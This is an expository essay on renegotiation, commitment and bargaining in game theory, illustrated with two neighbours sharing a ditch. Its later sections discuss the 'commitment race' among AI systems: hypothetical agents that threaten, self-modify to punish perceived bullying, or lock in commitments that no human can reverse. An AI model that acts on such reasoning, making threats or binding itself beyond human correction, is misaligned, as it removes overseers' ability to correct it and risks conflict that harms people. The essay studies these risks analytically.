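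The two studies are not perfectly comparable. Erlei and Reinhold ran only two sessions of 20 people for each version, and their buyers didn't learn how profitable each type of contract had been for others. Most of their participants studied business or industrial engineering, whereas the Zurich sessions excluded economists and psychologists. Even so, a result that changes this much between two groups of students is a weak basis for predicting exactly how often people will shade.

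### Two parties with no outside market

Ruth and Omar have the only houses on the ditch, so, like two great powers negotiating a treaty, they have no market price to help them judge what share of a repair bill is fair. Fixing a term in the contract prevents later haggling over it, but doesn't make the term seem fair. The experiments suggest that if Ruth drafts a rigid contract and tells Omar to take it or leave it, he may resent the contract itself and do no more than it requires.

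But the evidence on such cases is mixed. Fehr, Hart and Zehnder discuss an experiment by Brandts, Charness and Ellman (2013) in *How Do Informal Agreements and Revision Shape Contractual Reference Points?* Nobody competed for the contract in that experiment, yet rigid contracts still did somewhat better than flexible ones when the two sides couldn't communicate. When they could talk freely throughout the trading stage, conflict fell under both types of contract, and flexible contracts did clearly better. In the competitive setting, Fehr and colleagues let buyers make non-binding announcements beforehand of what they would pay at each cost. This made low quality only moderately less common under flexible contracts.

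It therefore makes sense for two neighbours to fix the terms where one's gain is the other's loss, such as how to share the bill. Neither should control how those terms are chosen, so they might ask an outsider to propose the shares. They can leave the method of repair open, because both want the cellar dry. If a payment has to vary, they should agree on a narrow range and discuss what would justify each amount. This advice goes beyond the experiments, which mostly involved anonymous strangers with no future relationship to protect. Ruth and Omar will meet again next winter, which gives each of them another reason not to shade.

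The parties may also want to reopen a fixed term when circumstances clearly change. Fehr and colleagues tested a version of this by letting buyers replace a contract on their own after learning the cost. When the cost was high and buyers raised a rigid price so that the sale could go ahead, sellers chose low quality only 15 per cent of the time, about as often as under flexible contracts. When the cost was low and buyers left the rigid price alone, sellers didn't seem to resent them for not raising it, and the rate of low quality stayed at 6 per cent. Buyers therefore earned more from rigid contracts they could revise than from flexible ones. But when buyers cut an agreed price, sellers chose low quality more than half the time.

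## Can a commitment last if both sides would later prefer to change it?

The tight contract for the sluice gate helped Ruth only because the neighbours couldn't rewrite it in spring. An agreement is *renegotiation-proof* if the parties would never both prefer to replace it. Many useful agreements fail this test, and the parties to such an agreement may both end up worse off if they know they can change it.

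Ray (2006), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, gives a small example. Two players play this game twice, and the row player's payoff comes first:

| | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **A** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 5, 0 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **C** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both choose A, each could gain 1 by switching to B. As in Myerson's two-round game, a second round can remove this incentive. The players agree to play A first, then B if both played A and C if either did not. Cheating gains a player 1 in the first round but loses them 2 in the second, so both comply and each gets 7 in total.

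If the players can talk again between the rounds, they will agree to play B even after one of them has cheated, because both would still rather have 3 than 1. The cheat therefore loses nothing, and both players can see this from the start. So they play B twice and get 6 each, 1 less than they would get without the second conversation.

### Insuring a worker who has finished the work

Incentive pay has the same weakness. Suppose Ruth hires Omar in September to reline the ditch, and a lining that lasts the winter is worth 100 units of money to her. The lining lasts three times in four if he works carefully and one time in four if he doesn't, and only he knows how carefully he worked. Ruth doesn't mind risk in this example. Omar's utility is the square root of his pay, and working carefully lowers it by 2. He could earn 25 units elsewhere, which would give him a utility of 5.

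The cheapest contract that makes careful work worth his while pays 64 units if the lining lasts and 16 if it fails:

- Careful work: ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 4 − 2 = 5
- Careless work: ¼ × 8 + ¾ × 4 = 5

Omar is just willing to be careful. Ruth pays him 52 units on average and expects a profit of 23.

In October the work is done, but nobody knows yet whether the lining will last. Omar's pay still depends on that, although it can no longer affect how he works. If he was careful, this uncertain pay is worth 49 units to him and costs Ruth 52, so both would prefer a fixed payment of, say, 50. But if Omar expects in September to be offered this later, he will work carelessly and collect the 50 units anyway.

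Fudenberg and Tirole (1990), in *Moral Hazard and Renegotiation in Agency Contracts*, proved that an employer who can renegotiate at this stage can't ensure that the worker is careful. In equilibrium the worker chooses at random between being careful and being careless. In October, Ruth then offers Omar a choice between the original gamble and a fixed 25 units, and he takes the fixed payment if he was careless. She would like to make the gamble safer in case he was careful, but then he would also prefer it if he was careless, unless she raised the fixed payment. If carelessness is likely enough, raising the payment costs her more than the safer gamble saves, so she leaves the terms as they are.

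With these numbers, a formula in the 1988 working paper by Fudenberg and Tirole puts the highest probability of careful work that can survive renegotiation at 10/13, or about 77 per cent, and Ruth's expected profit falls from 23 units to 17.7. Omar does no better than he would elsewhere, with or without renegotiation, but if the contract had promised him a share of her profit, he would lose too. Ruth could raise the probability to 80 per cent by paying him more in every case (81 or 25 for the gamble, or a fixed 36), but she would gain from this only if a sound lining is worth more than about 790 units to her.

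Fudenberg and Tirole show that the randomness in a worker's choice of how hard to work can stand for something the employer can't see, such as small differences in how much workers dislike effort.

The result depends on who makes the new offer. Wickelgren (2003) reports in *Moral Hazard and Renegotiation* that later papers by Ma and by Matthews found that the original incentives can survive if the worker makes the offer. One possible reason is that Ruth may take a request for a fixed payment as a sign that Omar was careless.

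Fudenberg and Tirole suggest that their theory may explain why executives can often choose how risky their pay is, and why that pay often doesn't depend on how the firm does after they retire. They offer this as a casual impression of executive pay, and other explanations could fit the same facts.

### When a choice gives away a secret

In October Omar knows how he worked, and Ruth doesn't. A related problem arises when one party has a secret from the start and reveals it through its choices. Suppose Omar has a pump he doesn't need. There is a 60 per cent chance that it is worth 100 units to Ruth and a 40 per cent chance that it is worth 40, and only she knows which. If Omar could bind himself to a single price, he would ask for just under 100 units and expect to receive about 60 on average.

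If Ruth refuses, though, Omar learns that the pump is worth only 40 to her, and both would then welcome a sale at slightly less than 40. Ruth would foresee this and refuse even if she valued the pump at 100. In *Contract Design with Limited Commitment*, Gretschko and Wambach (2018) derive the well-known result that a seller who can always make another offer without delay can charge no more than the least eager buyer would pay, provided that even this buyer values the object at more than it costs the seller. Omar therefore gets 40 units instead of 60. Dewatripont (1989) studied how information that emerges over time undermines labour contracts, and Hart and Tirole (1988) studied the problem between buyers and sellers.

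Gretschko and Wambach also consider a seller who offers several qualities at different prices. With full commitment, the seller gives less eager buyers a quality that is too low, so that eager buyers won't pretend to be less eager. Once a buyer has picked a low-quality version, both sides would gain from an upgrade. Without commitment, the seller does best to offer fewer versions, each of which appeals to a range of buyers, so that a buyer's choice reveals less. The terms then last because the seller still doesn't know exactly how eager each buyer is, just as Ruth's uncertainty about Omar's work kept her from rewriting his pay.

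### Why an optimal contract can be renegotiation-proof

Economists often simplify their analysis by considering only contracts that the parties would never rewrite. Fudenberg and Tirole justify this as follows. Suppose Ruth signs one contract in September and expects to replace it with a second in October. She could have offered the second contract in September. She and Omar would not then replace it with a third, because if a third contract were better for Ruth and acceptable to Omar however he had worked, she would have replaced the first contract with the third in October instead of the second.

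The argument relies heavily on Ruth making all the offers. It also requires that the parties foresee their later bargaining and can write in September anything they could write in October, which isn't true of neighbours who never considered that a main might burst.

The argument shows that the power to renegotiate gives Ruth nothing she couldn't have put in the first contract and rules out some contracts she would have liked to use. People may still change their contracts. For example, Ruth could sign only the 64-or-16 gamble in September and offer the fixed 25 units as an alternative in October, with the same result.

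In earlier work, Fudenberg, Holmström and Milgrom found that the restriction leaves the parties no worse off if they know each other's preferences between contracts whenever they might renegotiate, and if the worker can borrow and save freely. Ruth and Omar don't meet the first condition, because how much Omar values the gamble depends on how he worked.

### How much can a contract still achieve?

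Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1992), in *Renegotiation-Proof Implementation and Time Preferences*, describe a seller who must spend money before learning what the product is worth to the buyer. In a version scaled up tenfold, production costs 12 units and the product will be worth 10 or 20, with equal probability. The average value is 15, so the seller should make the product. A fixed price of 14 would cover the cost, but a buyer who values the product at 10 can refuse to pay it. A price of 9 when the value is 10, and 17 when it is 20, would suit both kinds of buyer and bring in 13 on average. By the time of the sale the seller also knows the value, but no court can check it.

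The contract could set up a procedure in which the parties state the value and can challenge each other, with some moves leading to no sale. Fear of losing the sale would make them state the value truthfully. But if a sale were about to be lost, both would rather agree on a price, so the threat isn't credible. Rubinstein and Wolinsky prove that if the parties can escape every wasteful outcome, the only contracts that work set one price for all cases. Here that price could be no higher than 10, so the seller won't produce.

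The second result is more encouraging. If reaching a new agreement takes time and delay is costly, a contract can punish a false statement by postponing the sale. The parties can't avoid the delay by renegotiating, because that would take just as long. Almost any sensible price rule becomes possible again, including 9 and 17. The severe limit in the first result therefore depends on assuming that people can renegotiate instantly and for free.

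Renegotiation can do more damage when one party's investment benefits the other. Suppose Omar can spend 4 units on a better design that makes the sluice gate worth 10 units more to Ruth. If they have no contract and split the gains equally later, he gets 5 of the 10, so he does the work. If they have already fixed the price, he gets nothing for it, so he doesn't do it. If the better design costs 6, he won't do it in either case. Evans (2005), in *Simple Efficient Contracts in Complex Environments*, reports Che and Hausch's (1999) finding that when such investments matter and the parties can't commit not to renegotiate, having no contract may be best.

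Evans argues that this is too pessimistic. Most earlier work, including the standard approach of Maskin and Moore (1999), assumes that renegotiation has a single predictable outcome. In his model, one party sets the terms and the other has an option to accept them that never expires. Since accepting and holding out for something better can both be reasonable, the second party's choice can depend on how well each side invested, which gives both a reason to invest properly. Sometimes one party must also leave a deposit. Evans proves that an efficient equilibrium exists, but the same game has worse ones, so the parties need a shared understanding of what counts as good behaviour.

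### Should courts enforce a ban on renegotiation?

Ruth and Omar could try to solve the problem in September by adding a clause that forbids any change to his pay, but a court wouldn't hold them to it. Justice Cardozo stated the American rule in 1919: "Those who make a contract, may unmake it."

They could instead promise to pay a third party a large sum if they ever changed the contract. But in October they could offer the third party a small sum to release them from that promise, and the third party would accept because it would otherwise receive nothing.

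*Should Contractual Clauses that Forbid Renegotiation Always be Enforced?* (Schmitz, 2005) describes the resulting dispute. Oliver Hart maintains that nobody can rule out renegotiation in practice. Maskin and Tirole reply that, in an ideal world, parties could register their contract with a court that would refuse to recognise any later version. The legal scholar Christine Jolls and Schwartz and Scott argue that the law should let people bind themselves in this way, while Kevin Davis sees some wisdom in the present limits.

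Schmitz points out that the possibility of changing circumstances isn't enough to justify the present rule, because parties who want flexibility can leave the clause out. His own argument concerns contracts that the parties fully understand. An employer hires a worker with no savings for two jobs, one after the other. Each job earns the employer 40 units if it succeeds. Effort costs the worker 10 and raises the chance of success from 25 to 75 per cent. (The numbers are chosen to fit Schmitz's formulas.) Both parties are risk-neutral, and the worker can't pay fines, so the employer has to motivate him with a bonus of 20 for each success.

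The employer can save money by threatening to offer no bonus for the second job if the first fails. Success in the first job then also earns the worker a chance at the second bonus, so the employer can cut the first bonus to 15. But after a failure, both would rather restore the second bonus, because restoring it raises the employer's expected profit on that job from 10 to 15 units and leaves the worker 5 better off.

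| | Employer's profit | Worker's gain | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Court enforces the ban | 32.5 | 5 | 37.5 |
| Court ignores the ban | 30 | 10 | 40 |

The ban makes the employer richer by making the threat believable, but the worker loses more than the employer gains. If the worker had savings, he could pay her in advance for a contract without the threat, and they would choose whichever contract gave them more in total. Similarly, in the pump example, when Omar can't hold out for 100 units, he loses 20, but Ruth always gets the pump and their joint gain rises from 60 to 76.

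A court that enforced every such clause would therefore help Ruth get her ditch lined, but it would also help the employer squeeze her worker. Schmitz doesn't claim that bans are always harmful, and enforcing them is better in some variants of his model. A judge would find it hard to tell the two kinds of case apart, because in both the parties signed willingly and later want to change the terms.

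### Punishments that both sides want to abandon

States and neighbours often have no court to appeal to, and rely on the prospect of dealing with each other again. Suppose that every spring Ruth and Omar each decide whether to clear their half of the ditch. Ray uses these payoffs for the prisoner's dilemma:

| | Omar clears | Omar doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Ruth clears** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Ruth doesn't** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

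Let *δ* be the *discount factor*, the value today of a unit that arrives next year. The textbook way to sustain cooperation is to threaten that if either neighbour ever fails to clear their half, neither will clear again. Cooperating for ever is worth 2/(1 − *δ*). Cheating brings 3 this year and 1 in every later year, which is worth 3 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*). Cooperation is at least as good if

2 ≥ 3(1 − *δ*) + *δ*

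which means that *δ* must be 0.5 or more.

But if Omar does cheat, carrying out the threat leaves both neighbours with 1 unit a year when they could have 2. He can suggest that they forget the cheating and cooperate again, and Ruth gains by agreeing. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in an article also called *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, find it inconsistent to suppose that people who believe they can cooperate will stop for good because one of them once cheated. Yet if Omar expects to be forgiven, he can cheat to get 3 units this year and still expect 2 every year afterwards, so he has no reason to cooperate now.

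*Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (van Damme, 1986) showed that cooperation can survive renegotiation if the punishment for defecting rewards the player who carries it out. This disproved Farrell's 1983 conjecture that only permanent defection would survive.

### One year of penance

If Omar cheats, he must clear his half the following spring while Ruth leaves hers alone. He gets 0 that year and she gets 3, and then they go back to cooperating. If he refuses, he faces the same punishment the year after.

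This plan has to pass three tests:

- Omar mustn't gain by cheating. Cheating brings him 3 and then 0, and cooperating brings 2 and then 2. From the third year on, the two paths are the same. He cooperates if 3 ≤ 2 + 2*δ*, so *δ* must be at least 0.5.
- Omar must be willing to do his penance. If he does it, he gets 0 this year and 2 next year. If he refuses and does it a year late, he gets 1 and then 0. He does it now if 2*δ* ≥ 1, so *δ* must again be at least 0.5.
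- Ruth must be willing to punish him. She gets 3 during the penance and would get 2 if she let him off, so she prefers to go through with it whatever *δ* is.

The threshold is the same as for permanent punishment. Omar would still like to skip the penance, but Ruth won't agree because she would lose by it. In *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium* (1989), Farrell and Maskin confirm that renegotiation doesn't narrow the range of discount factors that allow cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

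The penance requires the neighbours to agree about who cheated. If leaves blow into the ditch overnight and each accuses the other of not clearing it, each will expect to be the one who rests next spring. The theory avoids this problem by assuming that each player sees exactly what the other did.

### Where penance is harder to arrange

The prisoner's dilemma is an unusually favourable case, because the punisher gets her best possible payoff while the offender is being punished. More generally, Farrell and Maskin prove that an agreement between two patient players can survive renegotiation if each player can be punished in a way that meets two conditions. The offender must get less than under the agreement, even when responding as well as possible, and the punisher must get at least as much. Günther (2017) found a mistake in the proof, but the conditions are still sufficient.

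Renegotiation can rule out many of the ways two firms might split a monopoly profit. Without it, patient firms could sustain almost any split. With it, each firm must get more than a ninth of the profit if they compete by choosing how much to produce, or more than about 32 per cent if they compete on price. A firm that gets too little has little to lose by cheating, and the other firm can't hurt it enough without giving up some of its own large share.

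Farrell and Maskin also describe a version of stone-paper-scissors in which the winner gets 1, the loser gets 0, and both get 0 if they make the same choice. The players could average 1/2 each by taking turns to win, but random play gives them only 1/3 each. Whatever a punisher does, the offender can earn at least as much as she does by responding well, so no punishment can both reward her and hurt him. Renegotiation therefore leaves the players with 1/3 each. But in *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games*, Evans and Maskin (1989) prove that in almost every two-player game, sufficiently patient players can reach an efficient outcome with a plan that passes Farrell and Maskin's basic test.

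That test compares only the paths within one plan. A plan never to clear the ditch also passes, because it contains nothing better to switch to. A stricter test rejects a plan if both players would prefer part of another plan that passes the basic test, but in some games no plan passes this stricter test. Bernheim and Ray (1989), who arrived at the basic test independently, proposed a different way to strengthen it. Under their version, neighbours with certain intermediate discount factors can cooperate only in cycles.

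Under all these tests, an old agreement stops binding the players once both prefer another. Farrell and Maskin mention a model by DeMarzo in which either player can insist on returning to the original plan at any time. Under that rule, patient players in many two-player games can sustain anything they could sustain without renegotiation. Miller and Watson (2009) model the negotiation itself, including what happens if it breaks down, and find that how well the players do depends on their relative bargaining power. With more than two players, some might also make a new agreement without the rest, a problem that Ali and Liu (2026) study.

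### What happens to threats

Most threats are more like permanent defection than penance. A strike, a lawsuit or a trade war usually hurts the side that starts it, and both sides would do better to settle. The threatened side can therefore expect an offer to settle, so it has less reason to fear the threat.

Suppose Omar builds a gate that will block the ditch on Friday unless Ruth pays him. A blocked ditch would cost her 50 units and him 10. How much he can demand depends on who can stop the gate from closing.

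- If nobody can stop it, Ruth is better off paying any sum below 50.
- If it takes both of them to stop it, she can refuse his demand and bargain on Thursday. Under Nash's rule, with both neighbours risk-neutral, she pays 20, and each of them is 30 units better off than with a blocked ditch.
- If Omar can stop it alone, he will do so to save himself 10 units, and she needn't pay anything.

Being able to renegotiate weakens Omar's threat in the second case but doesn't remove it, because the ditch will still be blocked if they fail to agree. It would also weaken a threat that Ruth made in self-defence. If she tries to stop Omar from neglecting the ditch by threatening a lawsuit that would be very expensive for both of them, he may neglect it anyway and count on settling. She would do better to threaten a punishment she would be glad to carry out, such as making him do all the clearing for a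 year.

When no such punishment is available, whoever makes the threat has a reason to rule out later talks. If stopping the gate takes two keys, Omar can throw his away and make sure Ruth knows, which lets him go back to demanding almost 50 units. As in Chicken, this goes wrong if Ruth has meanwhile committed not to pay.

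## Why would rational agents rush to commit?

If Ruth had committed first and shown Omar the proof, he would have kept his key. Each neighbour therefore has a reason to commit before the other does, even if neither has thought the matter through.

### The power to bind oneself

Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), later a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, gives the classic account of this tactic. Schelling argued that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In one example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay only $16,000. The seller knows the house is worth $20,000 to the buyer and won't believe him if he says $16,000 is his limit. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000 including the forfeit, which is more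 than the house is worth to him, so the seller must take $16,000 or keep the house. The seller might pay the third party to cancel the bet, but that is harder if the buyer has bet with many people.

Union leaders who want a wage of $2 and expect an offer of $1.60 may stir up their members until the leaders would lose their positions if they accepted less than $2. Schelling admitted that an observer can seldom tell whether negotiators do such things on purpose. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he recalled that the idea came to him in graduate school and that he then saw it constantly in negotiations over foreign aid.

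He also imagined a culture in which the words "cross my heart" make any offer absolutely binding. If buyer and seller meet in person, whoever says the words first wins. If they bargain by letter, an offer binds its writer on signing, but the other person doesn't know about it until the letter arrives. So two letters can cross in the post and leave both writers bound to prices that rule out a sale. Someone known to be unreachable by post has an advantage, because no letter can arrive in time to deter them.

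### When both sides try to commit

Economists usually model drawn-out bargaining either as an exchange of offers between impatient people or as a contest between people who may have a reputation for stubbornness. Dutta (2023) describes Schelling's theory as a third approach. Vincent Crawford formalised it in 1982. In his model, each side can try to commit to a demand, and only that side knows how much it would lose by backing down (Dutta 2011, *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*). Crawford showed that if large losses are unlikely, every equilibrium carries some risk of disagreement. An aggressive demand is tempting when the other side will probably give way, but both sides can reason like this, and occasionally both find they can't back down.

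Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen reached a starker result in 2008. According to *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, they showed that clashing attempts to commit may be unavoidable if people can try to commit only before negotiating and sometimes fail. Suppose Ruth and Omar have 100 units to divide and get nothing if they can't agree. Each can try, at a small cost, to commit to a demand. If neither is committed, they split the units equally. If only one is, the other takes what is left.

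If commitments never failed, one neighbour could take everything without a fight. If Ruth expected Omar to commit to taking all 100 units, she would get nothing whatever she did, so she might as well save the cost of trying to commit too. But if Omar's attempt might fail, Ruth should try, because she takes everything if he fails and she succeeds. The same reasoning applies to Omar. If each attempt succeeds with probability *q*, both succeed and they fight with probability *q*². When *q* is 0.5, they fight 25 per cent of the time and average 37.5 units each, before the cost of trying. When *q* is 0.9, they fight 81 per cent of the time and average 9.5.

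These models assume that people care only about their own money. *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) reports an experiment in which participants had 12 euros to divide. A proposer offered a split, and a responder accepted or refused it. If they failed to agree, the proposer received 2 euros and the responder nothing. In one version, the responder could first commit to refusing anything below a chosen amount. A selfish responder should have demanded 10 euros, leaving the proposer with 2, but responders typically demanded about half.

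In another version, both could commit at the same time. In theory the proposer had nothing to gain from committing, because she could wait and take whatever the responder's commitment left. Proposers committed anyway, mostly to an even split, and so did responders. By the later rounds, pairs in both versions with commitment almost always reached a deal, while pairs without it still failed fairly often. Chlaß and Miettinen think reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity explain this best. The result counts against the idea that the power to commit always leads to extreme demands, though the participants were people dividing a small sum with an obvious halfway point.

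### The commitment race

In 2019 the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *The Commitment Races problem* that AI systems might be less restrained. His argument concerns agents that choose actions entirely by their expected consequences, regardless of how their options came about. If such an agent learns of a credible threat, it gives in whenever it expects that to turn out better than resisting, even if somebody made the threat purely to exploit it. It also makes threats when it expects them to work.

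If two agents like this meet, whichever one learns of the other's commitment has to adapt to it. Each would therefore rather commit before learning what the other has done. Both would be better off if they first spent longer studying the world and each other, but an agent that keeps studying may discover a commitment it has to adapt to. So each is under pressure to commit before it knows enough to choose its commitment well.

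An agent can effectively commit first even if it acts later. Suppose Omar can predict on Monday that Ruth will sign a binding demand for 60 units on Friday. If he cares only about consequences, he will plan to settle for 40 before she has signed anything. If she can't predict him in return, she has effectively committed first. Being better at predicting others can therefore be a disadvantage in this kind of bargaining. Kokotajlo adds that an agent that becomes updateless, meaning that it follows the policy it would have chosen before receiving its information, in effect makes many commitments at once.

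He gives an example of how this could end badly. Two AI systems think briefly about game theory, and each modifies itself to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies it. One counts any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution as bullying. The other uses the *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution*, which gives both parties the same fraction of the most they could have hoped for, measured in utility. Years later they meet and end up in all-out war because each is trying to punish the other for bullying.

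Even a small difference between the two standards can cause conflict. Suppose the systems are dividing 100 units and get nothing if they disagree. One is risk-neutral and the other has square-root utility. Nash's rule gives the risk-neutral system 66.7 units, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives it 61.8, leaving 38.2 for the other. If each system insists on its share under the rule that favours it, their demands add up to 104.9 units, and both get nothing because of a gap of less than 5 per cent of the total.

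### How demands affect the risk

A simple game shows what drives the danger. Ruth and Omar again have 100 units to divide, but now each decides, without seeing the other's choice, whether to commit to demanding 60. Commitments always hold. Ruth's payoff comes first:

| | Omar commits | Omar doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Ruth commits** | 0, 0 | 60, 40 |
| **Ruth doesn't** | 40, 60 | 50, 50 |

This is a version of Chicken. In its symmetrical equilibrium, each neighbour commits with the probability *p* that makes the other indifferent:

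60(1 − *p*) = 40*p* + 50(1 − *p*)

This gives *p* = 0.2. Each neighbour expects 48 units, and they end up in conflict 4 per cent of the time. The same calculation gives much worse results for larger demands.

| Demand | Chance that each commits | Expected payoff | Chance of conflict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 0.2 | 48 | 4% |
| 75 | 0.5 | 37.5 | 25% |
| 90 | 0.8 | 18 | 64% |

Larger demands make committing more attractive because they bring more when the other neighbour hasn't committed and leave less for whoever gives way. Both neighbours would be better off if they could commit only to modest demands, but neither has a reason to do so unless the other does too. If Omar commits to 60 one time in five, Ruth expects 48 units from committing to 60 and 72 from committing to 90. Either demand clashes with his when he has committed, so asking for 60 is no safer for her than asking for 90.

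The equilibrium also assumes that each neighbour correctly estimates how likely the other is to commit. If both put it at 10 per cent, each expects 54 units from demanding 60 and 49 from holding back. Both therefore commit and end up with nothing.

The game also explains why Ruth might refuse to find out what Omar has done. If he knows that she will look before choosing, he commits to 60 and she settles for 40, which is 8 units less than she expects when neither can look. If she could look in secret, he would still commit only one time in five, and she would expect 56, because she could demand 60 whenever he hadn't committed. Looking hurts her only because he knows she will do it, as in the card-guessing game.

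### Does reputation prevent this?

People rarely behave like Kokotajlo's agents, partly because they have reputations to protect. A child who hands over lunch money today can expect to lose it again tomorrow, so refusing may be worth a fight. Kokotajlo accepts that concern for reputation protects people in most everyday situations, where the stakes are low, but he doubts that it will always protect AI systems. An AI might be harder to retaliate against than a human bully, and it might not expect to meet many other powerful agents who would exploit any weakness. It could also bind itself by rewriting its own code, whereas people find it hard to keep even a sincere vow of revenge.

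Reputation can also make a demand harder to withdraw. Schelling pointed out that a union that negotiates with many employers can credibly refuse to give way to one, because the others would notice. An insurance company can threaten a lawsuit more convincingly than a private motorist, since it has future claims to think about. So a concern for reputation makes people harder to bully, but it can also lock both sides into incompatible demands.

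Humans who want their threats to be believed may have a reason to hand decisions to AI. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that some commitments may be credible only if no human can reverse them. Humans would then also be unable to correct a commitment that turned out to be a mistake. But the inability to commit can cause conflict too. The same work suggests that Germany might have had alternatives to war with Russia if Russia could have credibly promised not to expand its influence.

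### Is there really any hurry?

An obvious objection is that an intelligent agent would see the danger and think longer before committing. In April 2025, the essay *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* developed this objection for artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI far more capable than any human. It considers agents that bargain at a distance by simulating one another. Such an agent needs to settle its commitment before it reads the other's, but it can choose when to read. Its only other deadline is the point at which it has used too much computing power for others to simulate it. Neither deadline seems to require a rash decision.

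An agent that waits to look could still guess wrong about what the other will demand. The essay therefore proposes commitments that limit the losses from small clashes. Suppose two agents are dividing 100 units and each has committed to 51. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49, and then another half unit for every unit by which its own share falls short of 51. Each side's losses lead it to destroy more of the other's share, until both are left with 47. They lose 6 units in total over a clash of 2, whereas a rigid commitment could have lost them everything. The extra punishment is meant to discourage gambling. Without it, an agent that would have got 49 anyway could demand 70 without risking any loss, hoping to meet someone who asked for only 30.

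The plan works only if an agent can think carefully about its own commitment without working out what the other agent will do. That may be difficult, because how much it should demand depends largely on what the other agent is likely to accept. The essay's author soon became less sure that agents could avoid imagining each other too accurately, and put the chance that the solution works at 75 per cent.

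Three days later the author reported a possibly fatal flaw in this plan. Suppose Ruth refuses all extreme demands, except from people who committed to them without knowing she would make this exception. The exception spares her pointless fights with these people, and it seems not to encourage anyone, since it covers only those who didn't know about it. But if many people make the same exception, committing to an extreme demand in ignorance becomes worthwhile again. The author still thought the plan might keep small clashes from turning into disasters, but this is a weaker claim than that the race is easy to solve.

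### Refusing to be exploited

Another reply is that a sensible agent wouldn't reward a commitment made to exploit it. If Ruth thinks an even split is fair, she can refuse Omar's demands more often the more unfair they are. Suppose she accepts a demand for 60 units with probability just below 5/6, and a demand for 90 with probability just below 5/9. Either demand then brings Omar slightly less than 50 on average, so he would do better to ask for half.

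DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, objects that this works only if Omar adjusts his demand to Ruth's policy. Ruth doesn't adjust her policy to his because she doesn't want him to exploit her, and he may reason the same way. If he has already committed to 60 without considering how she would respond, her policy can't deter him. She then gets 40 units five times in six and nothing otherwise, an average of about 33, whereas always accepting would give her 40. The policy may still be worthwhile if enough of the people she deals with take it into account.

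DiGiovanni argues that capable AI systems won't necessarily avoid such conflicts, because getting better at other problems doesn't guarantee getting better at this one. In a prisoner's dilemma, both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, and a conditional commitment can get them there. In Chicken or in dividing 100 units, the players disagree about which good outcome to aim for, and better tools for carrying out an agreement don't resolve that disagreement.

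How well a bargaining method works depends on who is on the other side, so capable agents may not converge on one best method as they might for proving theorems. A system that has mostly dealt with others who give in may learn to make high demands, while one that has mostly met stubborn opponents may learn caution. Even agents that share an ideal of rational choice could model a particular negotiation differently. An AI might also become powerful enough to enter dangerous negotiations before it is very good at bargaining.

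Having reasons to commit early doesn't make conflict the most likely outcome. DiGiovanni expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, because more kinds of agent will accept fair demands than unfair ones. Kokotajlo also said he wasn't certain the problem was big. There is still little direct evidence about AI systems. In its *Summer Update 2026*, the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, described a brief report on its first tests of how willing current models are to make commitments.

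### The time it takes to check

Agents that would yield to a commitment they had seen can still make incompatible commitments if checking takes time. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, published in April 2026, describes two AI systems that can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a resource. If each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before either finds out, as with Schelling's crossed letters.

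Suppose each system locks in its demand at a random moment within 100 days, unless it has already seen the other do so. If verification takes ten days, they collide whenever their chosen moments are less than ten days apart, which happens 19 per cent of the time. If verification takes one day, they collide about 2 per cent of the time. But neither system has a reason to choose its moment at random, since the first one to be seen gets 60 units and the other gets 40. If both rush to commit within the first ten days and verification takes ten days, a collision is certain.

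Faster checking would make such accidents rarer. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, the Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that AI systems could give each other copies of themselves to inspect until each understood the other's commitments. It also warns that strategic pressures early in the development of very capable AI could still lead to conflict. Even instant checking wouldn't settle who should get the 60 units. The slower side would see that it had lost, so both sides would have a stronger reason to commit quickly.

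### Commitments that give way

Ruth could try to avoid a collision by adding an escape clause. She commits to demanding 60 units unless Omar has committed to an incompatible demand, in which case she will take whatever is left. If both neighbours add such a clause and split the money equally when their demands clash, they never end up with nothing.

But if Omar knows that Ruth's commitment will give way, he can safely leave the clause out of his own. He then gets 60 units instead of 50, or 90 if he demands that much. If they both leave it out, both demands are rigid again and they get nothing. With demands of 60, choosing whether to include the clause has the same payoffs as choosing whether to commit, so the neighbours are still playing Chicken.

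Ruth might limit the clause so that it protects only people who committed without knowing about it. Omar would then have a good reason not to open her letters.

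## Can an agent keep to the plan it would have made before learning?

Omar could also read Ruth's letters and then act as if he hadn't. If his best plan before reading them would have been to ignore her demands, he can still follow it afterwards. Some decision theorists think a rational agent should always follow the plan that would have been best beforehand, even if it never made that plan. Their standard example involves a coin that has already landed.

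### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) describes Omega, an honest being that is very good at predicting people. Suppose Omega tells Ruth that it has just tossed a fair coin and got tails, and asks her for $100. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have given her $10,000, but only if it predicted that she would pay on tails. Ruth had never heard of the deal before, and she will never meet Omega again.

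Before the toss, a policy of paying was worth

½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950

and a policy of refusing was worth nothing. Now that the coin has landed, paying simply costs her $100. Omega doesn't have to be a perfect predictor. If it is right with probability *r*, paying was worth 5,000*r* − 50 beforehand and refusing was worth 5,000(1 − *r*), so paying was the better policy if *r* was above 0.505.

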